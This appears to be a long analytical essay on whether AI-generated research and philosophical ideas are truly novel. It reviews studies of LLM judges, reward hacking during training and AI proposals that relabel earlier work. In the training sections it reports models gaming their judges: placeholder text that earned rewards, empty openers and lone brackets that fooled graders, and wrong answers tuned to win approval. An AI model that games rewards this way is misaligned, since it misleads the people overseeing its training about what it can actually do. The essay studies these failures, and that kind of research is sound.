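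The study also tried to keep writing style from affecting the scores. All the proposals followed the same template, and an LLM rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts could no longer tell which proposals were the AI's. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They also reviewed another set of AI ideas, which one of the researchers had picked by hand from the same pool. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

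| | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues averaged over reviews, ideas or reviewers, but its small deficit in feasibility was not. The overall score correlated at 0.725 with novelty and only 0.097 with feasibility, so choosing ideas by overall score would mostly have favored those that looked novel, with almost no regard to whether they were practical.

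The ratings were also noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. The groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The same calculation gives 66 per cent for reviewers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9 per cent for papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Much of the difference is probably because reviewers of finished papers can see results.

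The model that ranked the ideas did even worse, at 53.3 per cent. It had seemed competent because it picked the accepted paper from a pair of ICLR submissions 71.4 per cent of the time. The researcher who chose by hand agreed with the model on only 17 of 49 ideas, and the hand-picked set scored higher on every measure. This is some evidence that a better judge can choose better ideas from the same pool, although a researcher in the field may simply share the reviewers' tastes.

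The AI's ideas had been selected from a larger set, which the model ranked by chance of acceptance at a conference rather than by novelty alone. In contrast, 37 of the 49 experts came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in only the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The study therefore did not quite compare AI and human ability. It shows that selected AI ideas can look newer to experts than ordinary human ones. It is less clear whether they were newer, and 80 of the reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not novel.

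### Carrying the ideas out

The same three researchers then tested whether the high scores would last. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without being told whether a person or the model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know whether each idea came from a person or the model, scored the papers. The table compares these scores with the ones the same ideas received as proposals.

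| | Experts' ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended slightly lower, but none of the final differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. When they counted each review separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas were overrated as proposals, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

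An idea's novelty score as a proposal was also almost uncorrelated with its novelty score as a paper (−0.02 for the 24 AI ideas and −0.08 for the 19 human ones). These samples are too small to rule out a real correlation of 0.3, but a strong one is unlikely.

Picking the best of 200 ideas can hardly explain all of the fall in the AI ideas' scores, even though ideas picked this way tend to disappoint. The scores came from human reviewers, who saw the ideas only after the model had chosen them. Selection could have inflated those scores only if the model and the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, and they agreed very little. Proposals by this model may have looked better than they were, with or without selection.

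The reviewers' comments suggest that those who read the proposals often assumed a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. They praised one AI idea for its planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out had an LLM evaluate the outputs instead, to save time and money. Six AI ideas, but no human ones, lost a planned human evaluation this way. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

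The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what had already been published. The second group of reviewers had more to read and spent longer on it, an average of 52.5 minutes against 32, so they may have recognised more of it from earlier work. But their form also defined novelty partly as bringing "fresh insights", and a method that fails brings fewer of them, so some of the fall may reflect disappointment with the results. A philosophy essay could lose apparent novelty in the same way if a full reading showed that its promising thesis rested on a bad argument.

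Both Stanford studies used a 2024 model, and all the ideas were about prompting. By January 2026, some of the testing no longer needed people. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for improving a baseline solution, then wrote and ran the code for them. The best of each model's 50 could already beat the baseline. This is also best-of-n selection, but the score is the measured result of an experiment, so persuasive writing doesn't raise it. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that such tests are costly and that their results depend on the implementer's skill as well as the idea's quality. GPT-5 completed far fewer of its ideas than the two Claude models did, which by itself doesn't show that its ideas were worse.

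Newer judges still have trouble when they see only the text. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) showed a judge 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and a rewrite of it that nobody had tested. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it look up literature did not prevent this. A few of those rewrites may have been improvements. But the researchers had usually arrived at their version because an experiment or a paper forced a change, and the final text doesn't show how much that should count.

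### A selection step that worked

A newer study, Yang and Shi's *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), gives some reason for optimism. It used hypotheses whose truth the researchers could look up. Their main source was NAS-Bench-201, a public table of how well small image-recognition networks perform on three datasets. A typical hypothesis says that changing one part of a network helps more when another part has a certain form. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses of this kind, 198 are true by the researchers' criterion.

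To measure surprise, Yang and Shi had other LLMs estimate the probability of every hypothesis and corrected the estimates for systematic error. They then calculated

excess truth = sum of (1 if the hypothesis is true, otherwise 0) − (the panel's probability)

A hypothesis that the panel gives a probability of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the model's score if true and subtracts 0.3 if false. A model can't gain much by repeating what the panel already expects, and it loses points for surprising claims that turn out false.

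Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best when it drafted 30 hypotheses and then, in a separate call, selected ten. It was instructed to keep those it rated at least 55 per cent likely but predicted other models would rate below 50 per cent. Compared with simply asking for ten hypotheses, this raised excess truth per set of ten from 1.10 to 2.87, and the share of true hypotheses rose from 79 to 83 per cent. Ten hypotheses drawn at random from the same drafts had an excess truth of only 1.32, so the improvement came mainly from the selection. Yang and Shi registered their predictions before the confirming runs, which makes it harder to attribute the result to chance.

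So selecting surprising claims need not mean selecting false ones. But the evidence comes from only one model on one benchmark, and the 240 hypotheses that Sonnet kept over 24 runs included only 93 different ones. Once Yang and Shi allowed for this repetition, the advantage over Sonnet's own probability estimates was not significant. Without the ten hypotheses that contributed most, the advantage disappeared in two of the three comparisons. About 0.73 of the 1.77 points came from avoiding false hypotheses, mostly near misses, rather than from finding surprising true ones. It is also unclear why the step worked, because the hypotheses that Sonnet kept were not the ones it rated likely when asked separately. And a hypothesis that surprises a panel of LLMs may already be familiar to an expert.

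The study's two-step procedure came from an automatic search in which Opus, another Claude model, kept revising the instructions and steps around Sonnet to raise a score. That score counted true hypotheses that the panel had thought unlikely. Another search used an LLM judge's rating of novelty and quality as the score. The resulting instructions banned two types of hypothesis because experts would find them obvious, but these were the types most often true.

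In every comparison Yang and Shi made, the judge's ratings rose while the share of true hypotheses fell by 46 to 68 per cent. With Opus as the generator, for example, the rating on NAS-Bench-201 rose from 8.25 to 8.88 out of 20, while the share of true hypotheses fell from 87 to 28 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, used as a second judge, also rated these sets more novel but gave them lower marks for quality. The first judge seems to behave like the one in the soundness example, whose errors grow as the reasoning gets worse. However, this was only one search, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

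Even the measure of excess truth could miss the damage. It rose in two of the six comparisons although most of the hypotheses were false, because the panel had also doubted them, which made the penalty for each small. Yang and Shi therefore recommend reporting the share of true claims alongside any score for surprise. A philosopher following this advice would need some claims whose truth she could check.

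### What could stand in for execution in philosophy

A philosopher can test a thesis by working out what follows from it. Suppose an essay proposes that an act is wrong whenever it would be disastrous for everyone to do it. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, which would be disastrous, so the thesis implies that it is wrong to become a dentist. This implication takes a minute to find and is a serious problem for the thesis. Li and Chen's scheme for recording how research ideas develop leaves room for this kind of test, because it treats a derivation that others can check as a result on a par with an experiment.

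Scoring complete arguments rather than proposals would therefore be sensible. Reviewers who read an abstract that promises to "answer the standard objections" may assume that the answers succeed, just as the Stanford reviewers assumed that an untested method would work. A full essay at least contains the answers. But an awkward consequence is less decisive than a failed experiment, because the author may restrict the thesis or accept the consequence. The test also assesses whether a thesis is true rather than original, so a relabeled position that has survived centuries of objections will pass easily.

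Li and Chen suggest judging the path to an idea as well as its final text. They recorded eight research projects and found that in each, the decisive change affected one part of the idea and came from a particular result or paper. A philosopher's drafts could similarly show, for example, which counterexample made her add a condition to her definition. This would help a judge tell whether an amendment was necessary or decorative. But a model can write a plausible history for any essay. Li and Chen note that code versions and experiment logs can confirm the order of events in a project but not the stated reasons. A philosophical project usually has no experiment logs.

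Agreement among several judges is another possible substitute. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training a number of different AIs and trusting them where they converge. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges, each with the earlier error variance of 4, score the ideas and their scores are averaged. If their errors are unrelated, the variance of the average error is 4/5, and the originality of the top-rated idea out of 200 rises from 1.2 to about 2.0. If three quarters of the variance comes from errors they all share, it rises only to about 1.3. Models trained on much the same texts probably do share many errors, and Yang and Shi cite work by Afrin and Shihab showing that nobody can tell from the scores alone how large the shared part is. Convergence is also an awkward test for new ideas, since most models may at first reject a good new thesis.

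Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has proposed choosing methods of reasoning rather than individual essays. Bentham's Bulldog presents this as a plan for superintelligent AIs and considers it arguably the most promising one. Developers would train several of these AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of principles for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories even when they have strange consequences. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the ones with the best record.

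Choosing a constitution by an AI's record of checked answers avoids much of the problem with picking the best of 200 essays. Luck has little effect on a record of thousands of answers, and there would be far fewer constitutions than essays to choose from. An AI also couldn't improve its record by sounding original.

The weakness is the step from questions whose answers can be checked to questions whose answers can't. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning in science may mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two AIs could forecast elections and prove theorems equally well but respond differently to a moral theory that implies a surgeon should kill one patient to save five with the organs. One gives up the theory, and the other keeps it and gives up the intuition that the killing is wrong.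 Their records might give no reason to trust one over the other. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a superintelligence would presumably lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem, and so might start with better intuitions. That would remove some errors, but it is not clear that either AI's verdict on the surgeon reflects such a bias. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several AIs with good records, which would reduce the influence of any one constitution's quirks but not of shared errors.

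Shulman's test also measures correctness, so an AI could do well on it without having a new idea. His approach may be easier to apply to judges of originality, because some questions about originality have checkable answers. For example, a model could restate a little-read philosopher's position in modern terms to test which judges can identify the source. Judges with a good record on such cases would deserve more trust with new essays, although they might still miss a predecessor in a tradition the test didn't cover.

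## Training a model on a novelty reward

Training changes which essays a model writes, whereas best-of-n selection only chooses among essays it already writes. If a judge overrates existing positions under new names, selection will often pick one, but a better judge could still find a good essay among the rejected drafts. After enough training on the first judge's scores, the model may no longer write the good essays.

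Suppose that renaming a known view and making a new argument each earn one point, but renaming takes one unit of effort and a new argument takes ten. With 100 units, a writer can earn 100 points by renaming or 10 by making new arguments. Each unit moved from arguing to renaming adds 0.9 points, so the highest-scoring plan contains no new arguments.

Training can have the same effect as choosing where to put effort, although a model makes no such choice. In this example, each draft takes one unit of effort. A renaming always earns a point, while an attempt at a new argument earns one only a tenth of the time. In each round the model writes 1,000 drafts, and training then sets each kind's share of the next round's drafts to match its share of the points. The table, rounded to whole numbers, starts with a model that attempts a new argument in 90% of its drafts.

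| Round | Attempts at a new argument | Successful new arguments | Renamings | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 474 | 47 | 526 | 574 |
| 3 | 83 | 8 | 917 | 926 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 991 | 992 |

The score rises fivefold while the number of new arguments falls from 90 to 1, so training would look very successful to someone who watched only the score.

A judge that caught more than 90% of renamings would reverse the trend, because renaming would then earn less than 0.1 points per draft. Awarding more than ten points for each new argument would also reverse it, but only if the judge could tell new arguments from renamings.

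### A model trained to propose research ideas

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to propose methods for answering research questions in computer science. They collected papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, leaving out any that had appeared before the model's knowledge cutoff. Other LLMs turned each paper into a question that did not give away its solution. The model earned a reward of 1 if its idea matched the paper's main contribution and 0 if it didn't. The researchers chose this reward over a novelty score because they thought LLMs detect similarity more reliably than novelty.

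In Boden's terms, this rewards P-creativity, since the paper's authors had the idea first. A philosophical version might train a model only on texts from before 1963 and reward it for finding Gettier's counterexamples. Nobody would have to rate originality, but a good idea that appears in no paper would get no reward. Salimi and colleagues concede that their reward may favour ideas resembling well-known work over radical ones.

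The model wrote eight ideas for each question. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each idea and was given the question, the idea and the real paper's abstract. Training then made the ideas that scored above the group's average more probable, which is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

The model found several ways to exploit early versions of the judge, such as writing very long or very vague ideas. The strangest appeared in a run where the average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training questions, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The researchers read some of the rewarded outputs and found that the model had written "... your answer here ..." in place of an idea. The judge had been given the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract extremely well and awarded the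 point.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts and several designs to fix the judge. They tested these on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled as matching or not matching a paper. In the final design, two copies of the judge model act as analysts, breaking the idea and the abstract into components and discussing whether they match. A third copy reads the discussion and decides. The analysts are also instructed to stop if the idea is only a placeholder, and not to supply an idea themselves.

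In the next table, precision is the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, and recall is the share of deserving ideas that received it.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| One LLM call | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Simulated peer review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Low recall is acceptable here because missing a good idea only slows training, whereas rewarding a bad one teaches the model to produce more like it. The perfect precision could partly be luck. Precision, recall and the reported accuracy of 0.78 together imply that the judge accepted only about 17 of the 177 ideas. A judge that was wrong about one acceptance in ten would still get 17 in a row right about one time in six. Salimi and colleagues also chose the design based on its results on these same 177 ideas, which makes a lucky result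 more likely.

The next table gives average scores out of 5. The LLM's scores are for questions from one of the conferences, and the experts' are for 30 open questions from doctoral students. The last column gives the scores when the trained model wrote ten ideas and picked one as the most novel.

| | Untrained | Trained | Trained, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, LLM | 3.77 | 4.14 | 4.28 |
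| Feasibility, LLM | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Effectiveness, LLM | 4.16 | 4.46 | 4.55 |
| Novelty, experts | 2.83 | – | 3.43 |
| Feasibility, experts | 3.29 | – | 3.13 |
| Effectiveness, experts | 2.93 | – | 3.38 |

Training probably made the ideas look newer without making them look less effective. The experts' scores can't separate the effect of training from that of selection, because the trained model chose from ten ideas and the untrained model did not. When the LLM compared ideas in pairs, the trained model's ideas scored 1.39 for feasibility, near the bottom of the scale, and the untrained model's scored at the top.

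It is harder to say whether the ideas were more original. The LLM evaluator was given only the question and the idea, with no earlier papers for comparison. In one published example, the trained model proposed detecting an LLM's false statements by asking it follow-up questions and checking whether the answers were consistent. Two of the rival systems also proposed consistency checks for the same question. This is a single example, but it shows that an idea can get a high novelty rating without being unusual.

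### Which loophole a model finds first

The placeholder trick probably came from the prompt, which contained a template with a bracketed slot for the idea. The model may have occasionally copied something like that slot before training began. Once the judge rewarded a copy, training made copies more common.

LLM judges have many flaws of this kind. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), some judges accepted empty openers such as "Thought process:" as correct answers up to 80 per cent of the time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which flaw a model will exploit first. Their answer is the one with the highest exposure:

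exposure = how often the model produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Researchers trained a very small model on maths problems with an LLM judge as its only reward. On its own, the model produced the 14 tricks being studied only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it to produce each trick at a chosen rate. A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

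In one later test, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86 per cent of the time and a lone curly bracket 69 per cent of the time. The model still learned to use the bracket, because it produced the bracket far more often. In three of four such runs, however, the model had switched by the end of training to the trick that the judge accepted more often.

Closing a loophole delayed reward hacking only slightly. In two 300-step runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had previously taken over, and another took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

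Exploitation happened only on hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. The version they used measures each response by

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If only one of eight responses earns a point, its advantage is about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each successful response if seven earn one. A successful trick therefore changes the model much more when honest attempts fail than when they also succeed.

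A request for an original philosophical thesis is hard in this sense because most honest attempts will fail. Relabeling is also likely to have high exposure. Suppose a model relabels a known view in 40 per cent of its drafts and the judge accepts a quarter of those as original. The exposure is then 0.10. An outrageous claim that always impresses the judge but appears in only 1 per cent of drafts has an exposure of 0.01. On Lyu and colleagues' account, the model would learn to relabel first. This is an inference from work with a tiny model, maths problems and planted tricks, and it doesn't predict how often models trained on philosophy would find a loophole.

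### More convincing without being more correct

A wrong answer that looks right is harder to spot than a curly bracket. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on school maths problems. Each model judged its own answers without an answer key, and training favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou separately checked the answers against a key.

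In the main experiment, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, the judge's pass rate hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly. Rewarding the judge's approval therefore caused the rise in acceptances. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and cleanly set out, so padding doesn't explain why they passed.

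Other judges also accepted more wrong answers after the training. A larger Qwen3 model accepted 57 per cent of them before training and 77 per cent afterwards. A panel of three models from different developers, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, went from 44 to 65 per cent. When the training was done against this panel, its acceptance of wrong answers rose more, from 41 to 73 per cent, and a fourth judge that had played no part in the training also accepted more of them.

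Zhou also derives a limit on how far the judge can overstate a model's success:

judge's pass rate − true success rate ≤ 1 − true success rate

Because no pass rate can exceed 1, a judge has the most room to overstate accuracy when accuracy is low. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the models answer without reasoning first. When a model could reason, it got 84 per cent of a similar set of problems right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 points. If 5 per cent of a model's philosophy essays were original, a judge could overstate that share by up to 95 points.

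In a repeat with a Gemma model, only three of five runs showed the inflation. All the judges were also small by current standards, so the experiments don't show how a frontier model would do as a judge. But choosing the judge's favourite of 16 computer programs, with no training, produced a similar gap. The judge's pass rate was 59 percentage points higher than the share of chosen programs that worked.

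The judge still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain. That fell to 1 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's. The judge could already solve these problems. A version that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer also worked as a training reward, and the inflation disappeared.

In philosophy there is no single answer for the judge to write down. The judge could instead list the known positions on a question before reading an essay, then pick the one that the essay's thesis most resembles. This might keep a new phrase in the essay from influencing which positions the judge uses for comparison, but it would need its own test. Zhou's method depends on answers that match exactly, and he leaves open-ended writing to future work.

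Training can also amplify a judge's bias. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that withheld correct answers they could have given, because the judge had underrated answers of that kind. The judge underrated them only somewhat, but the models withheld them as a rule, and using a panel of judges did not fix this. Similarly, a judge that slightly undervalued plainly written essays might produce a model that never wrote plainly.

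### Rewarding real results

A model may settle on a few safe ideas even when its reward comes from experiments rather than a judge. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose improvements to existing code. An automated system ran each proposal, and the reward was the measured result.

In one task, the model suggested ways to train a small language model. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the best result in each round did not improve. At the start, 51 of the 128 proposals in a round used one of two simple ideas. One replaced a standard way of rescaling numbers inside the network with another, and the other averaged several saved versions of the small model. By the end, 119 of the 128 used one of these ideas.

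Rewarding real outcomes narrowed the range of ideas. Both ideas could improve the result, so neither was a cheat. But GRPO raises the average reward, so an idea that gets 0.5 every time beats one that gets 5 once in twenty attempts, which averages 0.25. Complicated ideas were also more likely to fail to run, and then they got no reward. This is probably why the model's reasoning before each proposal became much shorter.

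The researchers tried subtracting points for similarity between proposals. They saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped early, so this is weak evidence against such a penalty. They improved the best result by leaving the models unchanged and adding earlier proposals and their results to the prompt. This cut the small language model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

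If philosophers rewarded a model whenever its argument survived their objections, they might see the same narrowing. A modest amendment to a familiar theory survives more reliably than an ambitious new argument, so training a model on its average survival rate would do little to encourage ambitious arguments.

### Warning the judge about superficial changes

An obvious remedy is to tell the LLM judge not to reward superficial changes. Salimi and colleagues used such a prompt to evaluate their finished model. Under that prompt, an idea that mostly relies on established methods with "minor tweaks" gets 2 out of 5 for novelty, and a direct copy gets 1. But they did not use the prompt in training, so the model had no chance to learn which superficial changes the judge would still reward.

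Salimi and colleagues' simulated peer review comes closer to a test. In this version, the judge checked that ideas were specific and on topic, then compared them for novelty. The researchers report that this stopped some exploits but introduced "novelty-manipulation artifacts", which suggests that the model learned to influence the novelty judgment. They give no figures for this, and they abandoned the design.

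*NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes whole research papers and searches databases to discard hypotheses that overlap with earlier work. An LLM judge scores the originality of its ideas. The trainable part of the system learns from users' written comments, not this score, so these results also don't show whether the score would still measure originality after a model was trained on it.

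Other evidence suggests that a warning alone will not be enough. A stricter prompt did not remove the effect of assertive wording on AI reviewers, and when Zhou instructed judges to recompute answers, they still accepted most of the wrong ones. Zhou also found that two judges rejected too many programs under a strict prompt and accepted too many bad ones under a lenient prompt. A strict prompt may therefore lower every score without helping the judge tell new ideas from old ones.

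A warning may reduce the judge's errors and still leave relabelings earning more rewards than new arguments. Suppose it halves the judge's errors on the model that relabels in 40 per cent of its drafts, so that exposure falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the same model finds a new argument in one draft out of fifty, and the judge accepts every one, new arguments have an exposure of 0.02. The judge would still give relabelings 2.5 times as many rewards as new arguments.

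Lyu and colleagues' method offers a first check of such prompts. They estimated how often a model produced each trick from 4,000 responses, about 5 per cent of the number in one training run. For philosophy, experts would have to identify the relabeled positions in the sample, which takes longer than checking for a curly bracket. A full test would then require training one model with the warning and another without it, and giving experts time to search for predecessors of each model's essays.

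### Philosophers grading AIs that grade their successors

In the plan Bentham's Bulldog calls an "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AIs, which then grade their successors. The plan relies on people recognising philosophy that is better than their own, as many do when they read the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Graders would assess the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they agreed with the conclusion. Each generation could then become somewhat better than its graders, up to the limit of what those graders can competently assess.

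One of the blogger's own doubts is that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally competent, in which case more competence would not settle which is right.

Training adds another problem, which can begin on the first rung. A philosopher may recognise Parfit's quality without recognising every imitation of it. In the earlier example, the model starts with one renaming in ten drafts. If philosophers catch four renamings out of five, a renaming earns 0.2 points on average, while an attempt at a new argument still earns only 0.1. The ratio of renamings to attempts then doubles with each round, and after seven rounds more than nine drafts in ten are renamings. This happens even though the graders are good at their job, because an attempt produces a new argument less often than a renaming gets past them. Real philosophers might also be misled more often as training goes on. Zhou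 cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught language models to mislead their raters.

A model that has learned to write renamings won't necessarily overrate them when it acts as a judge. But if its training also teaches it that renamings count as original, it will pass that mistake on to the next generation of models. Relying on agreement among several AI judges may not prevent this, since Zhou's panel shows that a model can learn to produce errors that all the judges accept.

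The ladder would be safer if philosophers kept checking a sample of essays at every rung and never used the results as a reward. Zhou's hidden answer key served as this kind of check, and it showed that the judge's pass rate rose while the number of correct answers did not. On the higher rungs, humans may be unable to tell whether an argument is good. But if somebody finds a passage of Hume that contains an essay's thesis, a philosopher can often recognise the thesis there, even if they could never have written the essay.

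## Old positions under new names

To expose a relabeled position, someone has to find the earlier work and see that it contains the same view. People who rate a text for novelty may never look for that work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore told 13 researchers in natural language processing to assume that an AI system had taken its ideas from existing papers, and to find those papers.

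### Fifty documents and their sources

The experts examined 50 research documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with the Stanford researchers' code, on topics the experts had named as their specialities. Four were proposals the Stanford team had published as examples, and ten were sample papers from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers part by part). A 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism, and asked the researchers who wrote the supposed sources whether they agreed.

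Those authors confirmed the charge for 12 documents, or 24 per cent. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for six more, and including these raises the share to 36 per cent. The authors who replied seem to have rejected about a third of the claims, since the published counts suggest they upheld 12 and lowered six to a 3 or a 2. If the missing authors had rejected the same proportion, the total would be 32 per cent. The experts gave only two of the 50 documents a 1.

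Developers had picked 14 of the documents to show what their systems could do. Source authors confirmed plagiarism in five of those (36 per cent), compared with seven of the 36 new proposals (19 per cent). Fourteen documents are too few for a firm comparison, but the developers had evidently missed the plagiarism in examples they chose themselves.

Gupta and Pruthi's instructions strongly encouraged the experts to find copies. They told the experts that the right mindset was suspicion, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases because these would support the study's hypothesis. Confirmation by the source authors offsets some of this bias, though authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. However, the experts had limited time to search and may have missed copies, and Gupta and Pruthi regard their figure as a lower bound.

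The sample was also small. Even if the 50 documents had been chosen at random, 12 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 14 to 37 per cent. All the documents came from 2024 systems, so the rate may be different for current ones. The study also included no human proposals, so it isn't evidence that AI systems copy more than people do. Si and colleagues had dropped one of their 50 human ideas because it essentially paraphrased the abstract of an existing paper, but they did not ask experts to look for sources of the other 49.

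### How a matrix became a resonance graph

One of the Stanford examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", received a 5. It proposed a way to tell how uncertain an LLM is about an answer. The experts traced it to *Generating with Confidence* (2023) by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who agreed with them. Both methods ask the LLM the same question several times and measure how well its answers fit together. The table lists the steps, using the summary of Lin's method in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025).

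| Step | Lin, Trivedi and Sun | The AI system's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Get several answers | Sample responses to one question | Generate diverse "solution attempts" |
| Compare every pair | Score their similarity | Rate their consistency and mutual support |
| Combine the comparisons | Weighted adjacency matrix | "Resonance graph" |
| Calculate uncertainty | Use properties of the matrix | Use properties of the graph |

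A weighted adjacency matrix is a grid of numbers that records how strongly each pair of items is linked. Suppose the LLM gives three answers, and the first two nearly agree:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Answer C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 |

One of Lin's measures compares the sum of all the entries with the most it could be:

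uncertainty = 1 − (sum of entries / number of answers squared)

The entries add up to 5.4 out of a possible 9, so the uncertainty is 0.4. If all three answers agreed perfectly, it would be 0. The "resonance graph" would show the same answers as three dots, joined by lines with strengths of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The grid and the graph hold the same information, so each can be worked out from the other. The proposal's next step is to score the dots with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by their links. Because every link here runs equally in both directions, PageRank ranks the dots much as the row totals do.

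The proposal differs slightly from Lin's method. It has an LLM judge whether two lines of reasoning support each other, and it adds a standard statistical step to turn the result into a probability. One of the Stanford study's reviewers thought the method might be more general than existing ones if it went beyond comparing final answers. But this would be a refinement of Lin's method, and the proposal presents the whole approach as new.

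Three reviewers in the Stanford study each gave the proposal 6 out of 10 for novelty, which on their form meant it was probably different enough for a new paper. All three knew of related methods that check whether an LLM's answers are consistent. One had looked for earlier work and said they had never seen the idea of building a resonance graph. Reviewers may have failed to recognize the source because of its new name, although a busy reviewer could also have missed a paper about adjacency matrices.

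The case doesn't establish that the LLM learned to disguise existing work, which Gupta and Pruthi suggest as a possibility. A model that learned a method from its training text and was told to produce something novel could describe that method in new words without anything like a plan to deceive. Selecting drafts that seem novel would then favor those with the least familiar wording.

### Recognising a copy and finding its source

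Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors. They took 480 papers and had GPT-4o turn each into a proposal that disguised its origin. The table gives the percentage of these proposals that two LLMs identified as copies.

| What the LLM had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| The proposal alone | 1.3 | 32.7 |

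Two other tools, OpenScholar and Turnitin, caught none of a smaller set of 36 disguised proposals. OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, and Turnitin is a commercial service that many universities use to check student work. Among the real documents with confirmed sources, OpenScholar listed the right paper for one and Turnitin for none.

The gap between the first two rows suggests that the main difficulty is finding the source. If Claude recognises 89 per cent of the sources it sees, a detection rate of 51 per cent implies that the search found the source about 58 per cent of the time (0.513 / 0.888). Perfect recognition would raise detection only to 58 per cent, whereas perfect search would raise it to 89 per cent.

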